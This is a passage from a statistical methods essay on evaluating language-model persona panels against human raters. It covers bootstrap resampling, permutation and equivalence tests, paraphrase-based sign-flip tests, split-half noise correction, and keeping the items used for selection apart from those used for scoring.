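1. Draw 100 personas at random from the original 100, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw 60 items from the original 60 in the same way.
3. Keep every answer that a drawn persona gave to a drawn item, including all of its repeats. If a persona comes up twice and an item three times, each of their answers counts six times, as *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains.
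4. Recalculate the statistic, repeat the process a few thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) gave this method its name. According to *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018), it also works for smooth functions of the data other than averages if the dataset is large.

The intervals are usually a little too wide, because the method counts the variance of *ε* three times. In the example, this raises the estimated variance only from 0.00062 to 0.00066. If personas and items hardly mattered, the estimate could be up to three times too high. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, correct this by also resampling personas alone and items alone (in their case, experimental subjects and conditions). The corrected variance is

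2(*V*ₚ + *V*ᵢ) − *V*ₚᵢ

where *V*ₚ, *V*ᵢ and *V*ₚᵢ are the bootstrap variances from resampling personas, items and both.

When a developer resamples personas with replacement, the same persona can be drawn twice, and it agrees perfectly with its copy. The developer has to leave such pairs out of pairwise agreement, as Schütt and colleagues do for their pairwise distances. In a panel of ten, these pairs make up about a tenth of the total and would raise agreement from 58% to 62%.

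Items are often related too. If a developer writes ten response pairs for each of six prompts, the panel has 60 items but only six prompts. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), which edits texts to see how judges react, therefore resamples the original texts and keeps all the edits of each one together. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measures the cost of such clusters with the *design effect*,

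1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

where *m* is the number of items per cluster and ICC is the correlation between items in the same cluster. With ten items per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 60 items are worth about 21 independent ones.

Several wordings of one persona also belong in one group. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) resample whole personas whenever one persona contributes several related results.

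### Shuffling the persona labels

A *permutation test* can check whether the personas differ at all beyond noise. The developer needs at least two repeats per persona and item:

1. Calculate how often repeats of the same persona agree, averaged over all items.
2. On each item, shuffle the persona labels among all the answers. This breaks any link between persona and answer but leaves the label distribution of the item unchanged.
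3. Recalculate the agreement, and repeat the shuffle *B* times.
4. Count the shuffles that gave at least as much agreement as the real labels. The p-value is (1 + count) / (1 + *B*).

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) use this p-value in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* to test whether changing a prompt changes a model's output. They point out that the test is valid only if it shuffles the outputs themselves rather than the similarity scores between them, because scores that share an output are related.

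If 50 personas each judge 60 items twice and their answers split 70/30 on every item, shuffled repeats agree about 58% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If half of the personas choose A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5, the unshuffled repeats agree 66% of the time, far outside the shuffled range.

A small p-value shows that some personas answer some items differently from others, but not by how much. In this design, the result would usually be significant even if differences between personas made up only 5% of the variance. The misassigned toy panel would also produce a significant result, and so might a panel whose only differences come from the wording of the personas or from a fixed response order.

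### No significant difference is not proof of homogeneity

With too little data, the permutation test can miss real differences. If only ten personas judge 20 items twice, and the true between-persona share is 10%, the test would miss it more than half the time. Rauba and colleagues similarly warn that a non-significant result does not show that two output distributions are identical.

To show homogeneity, the developer needs an *equivalence test*, which assumes that the differences are large unless the data rule that out. Before collecting any answers, the developer sets a bound below which the differences are too small to matter for the panel's purpose. Priest preregistered such a bound for the study of consumer complaints.

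For example, a developer might call a panel homogeneous if the stable variance between its personas is less than half of the stable variance between people. These are four possible results, with confidence intervals for the ratio of the two variances:

| Interval for the ratio | Do the personas differ significantly? | Conclusion with a bound of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.30 | Yes | Homogeneous |
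| −0.05 to 0.20 | No | Homogeneous |
| −0.10 to 0.90 | No | Undecided |
| 0.60 to 1.10 | Yes | Not homogeneous |

The personas in the top row differ significantly from one another, but much less than people do. The data in the third row are compatible both with no differences among personas and with differences nearly as large as those among people.

Researchers should choose the bound before seeing the interval, because almost any panel can pass or fail with a suitable bound. The human variance is also uncertain, so the bootstrap has to resample the people as well.

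### Two ways to spend 6,000 calls

A developer with 6,000 calls could ask 100 personas about each of 60 items once, or 50 personas about each item twice. The table uses the variances from the length example and, for label shares, an item whose labels split 70/30.

| Quantity | 100 personas × 60 items × 1 repeat | 50 personas × 60 items × 2 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Average preference for longer responses (95% interval) | ±4.9 points | ±5.3 points |
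| Label shares on one item (standard error) | 4.6 points | 4.6 to 6.5 points |
| Agreement between different personas | Yes | Yes |
| A persona's general lean across items | Yes | Yes |
| A persona's stable reaction to one kind of item, apart from noise | No | Yes, on average |
| Between-persona variance share | No | Yes, on average |
| Permutation test among repeats | No | Yes |

With one repeat per item, a persona that often prefers long responses will still show that preference across many items. But if the persona departs from that preference on one item, the developer can't tell whether it would do so again, because *ε* includes both the persona's stable reaction to that item and noise.

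The second design makes the averages only slightly less precise. The loss is largest when each persona always repeats its answer, because the second answer then adds nothing and the standard error rises from 4.6 to 6.5 points. There is no loss if each persona's answers are pure noise, since a second answer is then as informative about label shares as an answer from a new persona.

Two repeats are enough to describe the panel overall but not on each item. When the true between-persona share is zero, the estimated share has a standard error of about 0.14 on a single item and about 0.02 when averaged over 60 items. The developer would need about 400 personas to reduce the single-item standard error to 0.05.

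A mixed design avoids some of this trade-off. The developer could ask 100 personas about 50 items once, then use the remaining 1,000 calls to repeat ten randomly chosen items with each persona. This keeps all 100 personas and estimates the average between-persona share with a standard error of about 0.03. Suchecki and Florès, and Kim and Cho, also repeated only a fraction of their panels.

Studies of human raters give conflicting advice on whether to collect more items or more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that using fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each can make comparisons between models more reproducible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice.

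The choice of statistic may explain much of the conflict. Estimates of an average over items improve mainly with more items, whereas estimating a label distribution requires many answers per item. In the DICES-350 simulation that kept raters together, Jensen-Shannon distance could distinguish the two models with 1,000 ratings at 100 per item. Accuracy against the majority label needed 5,000 ratings at 40 per item to do the same.

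### When one wording moves every persona

Repeating the same prompt can't show whether a result depends on its wording. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) developed a test for simulated surveys that accounts for the effect of wording. They had 100 shopper personas read a message from a customer who wanted to buy sneakers or boots, then say whether they would be interested in the product too. Helm and Priebe paraphrased each message many times and asked each persona about each paraphrase repeatedly, using ten Mistral and Qwen models.

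In a check for false positives, 50 paraphrases of the sneaker message were divided into two groups and compared as if they were different products. A standard sign test, which counts how many personas lean each way, should have found a difference 5% of the time. With 50 personas, it found one 31% to 72% of the time on nine of the ten models, while the tenth always answered yes.

The sign test failed because it treats the personas as independent, but an unlucky paraphrase can push many of them in the same direction. Helm and Priebe estimate that all personas shared between 9% and 48% of the variance caused by wording.

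Their test therefore treats paraphrases as the independent units:

1. For each paraphrase, average the difference between the two messages over all personas and repeats.
2. Average these differences to get the observed effect.
3. Flip the sign of each paraphrase's difference at random and recalculate the average, many times over.
4. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed effect.

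With 50 personas, this test gave false positives 2% to 8% of the time. It needs at least six paraphrases to reach significance at the 5% level. With five, there are only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible exact p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

When there was a real difference to find, paraphrases were worth more than repeats. These are the shares of tests that detected a difference between sneakers and boots with 50 personas and 100 calls per persona and message:

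| Model | 5 paraphrases, 20 repeats | 20 paraphrases, 5 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 16% | 67% |
| Mistral 14B | 49% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 29% | 90% |

Helm and Priebe advise adding paraphrases before repeats or personas. This suits their question, which was whether the panel as a whole prefers one message, but not the question of how much the personas differ.

A developer can combine the two aims by wording each persona's profile differently in its two repeats. Differences between personas that appear under both wordings are then more likely to come from who the persona is. The choice of model also needs checking, because the 8B models from the two families favored opposite products.

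### Removing noise from the human side

Sampling noise in human data can also make a simulated panel seem too uniform. Suppose two groups of people both split 70/30 between answers A and B on an item, and a developer has five raters from each group. The share of raters choosing A will have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points in each group, so the groups will often appear to differ. A panel that correctly gives both groups the same answers would then seem to have lost a real difference.

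A *split-half correction* removes this noise. The developer divides each group's raters into two halves and averages each half's ratings on every item. As with separate repeats of a persona, the covariance between the halves across groups estimates the true variance between groups. To correct differences between individuals instead, the developer needs each person's answers on two occasions.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) applied this correction to survey simulation. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated how appropriate 15 behaviors, such as kissing or arguing, were in ten situations each. Four models estimated the average rating in each society, five times per scenario. *Compression* is the standard deviation between societies in a model's estimates divided by the standard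 deviation between societies in the survey, so a value below 1 means the model's estimates vary too little between societies.

| Model | Compression | 95% interval, resampling scenarios | 95% interval, resampling behaviors | Compression after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 to 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.38 to 0.49 | 0.34 to 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.57 | 0.52 |
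| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.60 | 0.51 |

About a fifth of the survey's variance between societies was sampling noise. Removing it brought the models slightly closer to people, but the models still showed only about half the real variation. The intervals are wider when the researchers resample whole behaviors, because the ten scenarios for each behavior are related.

After exploring the GPT-5 data, Eriksson and colleagues preregistered a rule that the entire interval had to lie below 1 for each of the other three models. All three met it, which shows that they understate variation. The interval also lies below 0.8, so even a developer who considers a 20% loss of variation acceptable would conclude that the models lose too much.

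The correction removes noise from the survey but not from the models' estimates. Differences between societies accounted for only about 59% of the variance in GPT-5.4's averaged estimates. Removing the rest would lower the model's compression from 0.47 to roughly 0.36.

### Items that hide the problem

A panel can look accurate because people agree on most of the items. Suppose people split 95/5 on 48 items and 50/50 on the other 12. If every judge on the panel always gives the majority answer, the panel's average total variation distance from people is only 0.14. The distance is 0.05 on the 48 easy items and 0.50 on the 12 divisive ones. Reporting results separately by level of human disagreement would show that the panel fails to reproduce the split on the divisive items.

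Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared models with people in this way, using open-ended requests such as writing a metaphor about time. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs. They compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four model judges, none of which had a persona.

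The models' scores correlated less strongly with the human averages on the responses and pairs that people disagreed about most. For single responses, the most disputed groups contained the top 2% to 16% by entropy. The correlations were also weaker for responses of similar quality.

Part of this drop may occur because responses that divide people tend to have average ratings near the middle of the scale. A correlation usually falls when the averages being compared are closer together, even if the judge is no worse. Because the comparison used average ratings, it can't show whether a judge would reproduce the disagreement itself. But it suggests that results on uncontroversial items are a poor guide to results on divisive ones.

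### Keep selection and scoring apart

Jiang and colleagues used the same 25 labels to find the disputed responses and to score the models on them. With fewer raters, reusing labels this way can make even a perfect panel look homogeneous.

Suppose people split 70/30 on every item, five people rate each item, and the developer calls an item disputed if the vote is 3 to 2. About 44% of items will meet that definition by chance. Pairs of the original raters agree only 40% of the time on these items, because the developer has selected the ones where the sample happened to be more divided than the population. Pairs of personas in an accurate panel would agree 58% of the time, as would pairs of new raters on average, so the panel would wrongly seem too uniform when compared with the original raters.

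The developer could avoid this by using three raters to choose the items and the other two to measure human agreement. Because the two groups rate independently, chance disagreements among the first three don't affect the other two's ratings, and their agreement averages the correct 58%.

Inoshita used the same approach to estimate the best accuracy an emotion classifier could achieve. One group of annotators provided the estimate, and the other provided the labels for scoring the classifier. When the number of annotators was odd, the extra one went to the group used for the estimate.

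With 25 raters per item, the developer could use 13 to select items and the other 12 for scoring. Each half gives a less precise estimate than all 25 would, so some divisive items will end up in the wrong group. The developer can recover some of the lost precision by swapping the halves, repeating the analysis and averaging the two results.
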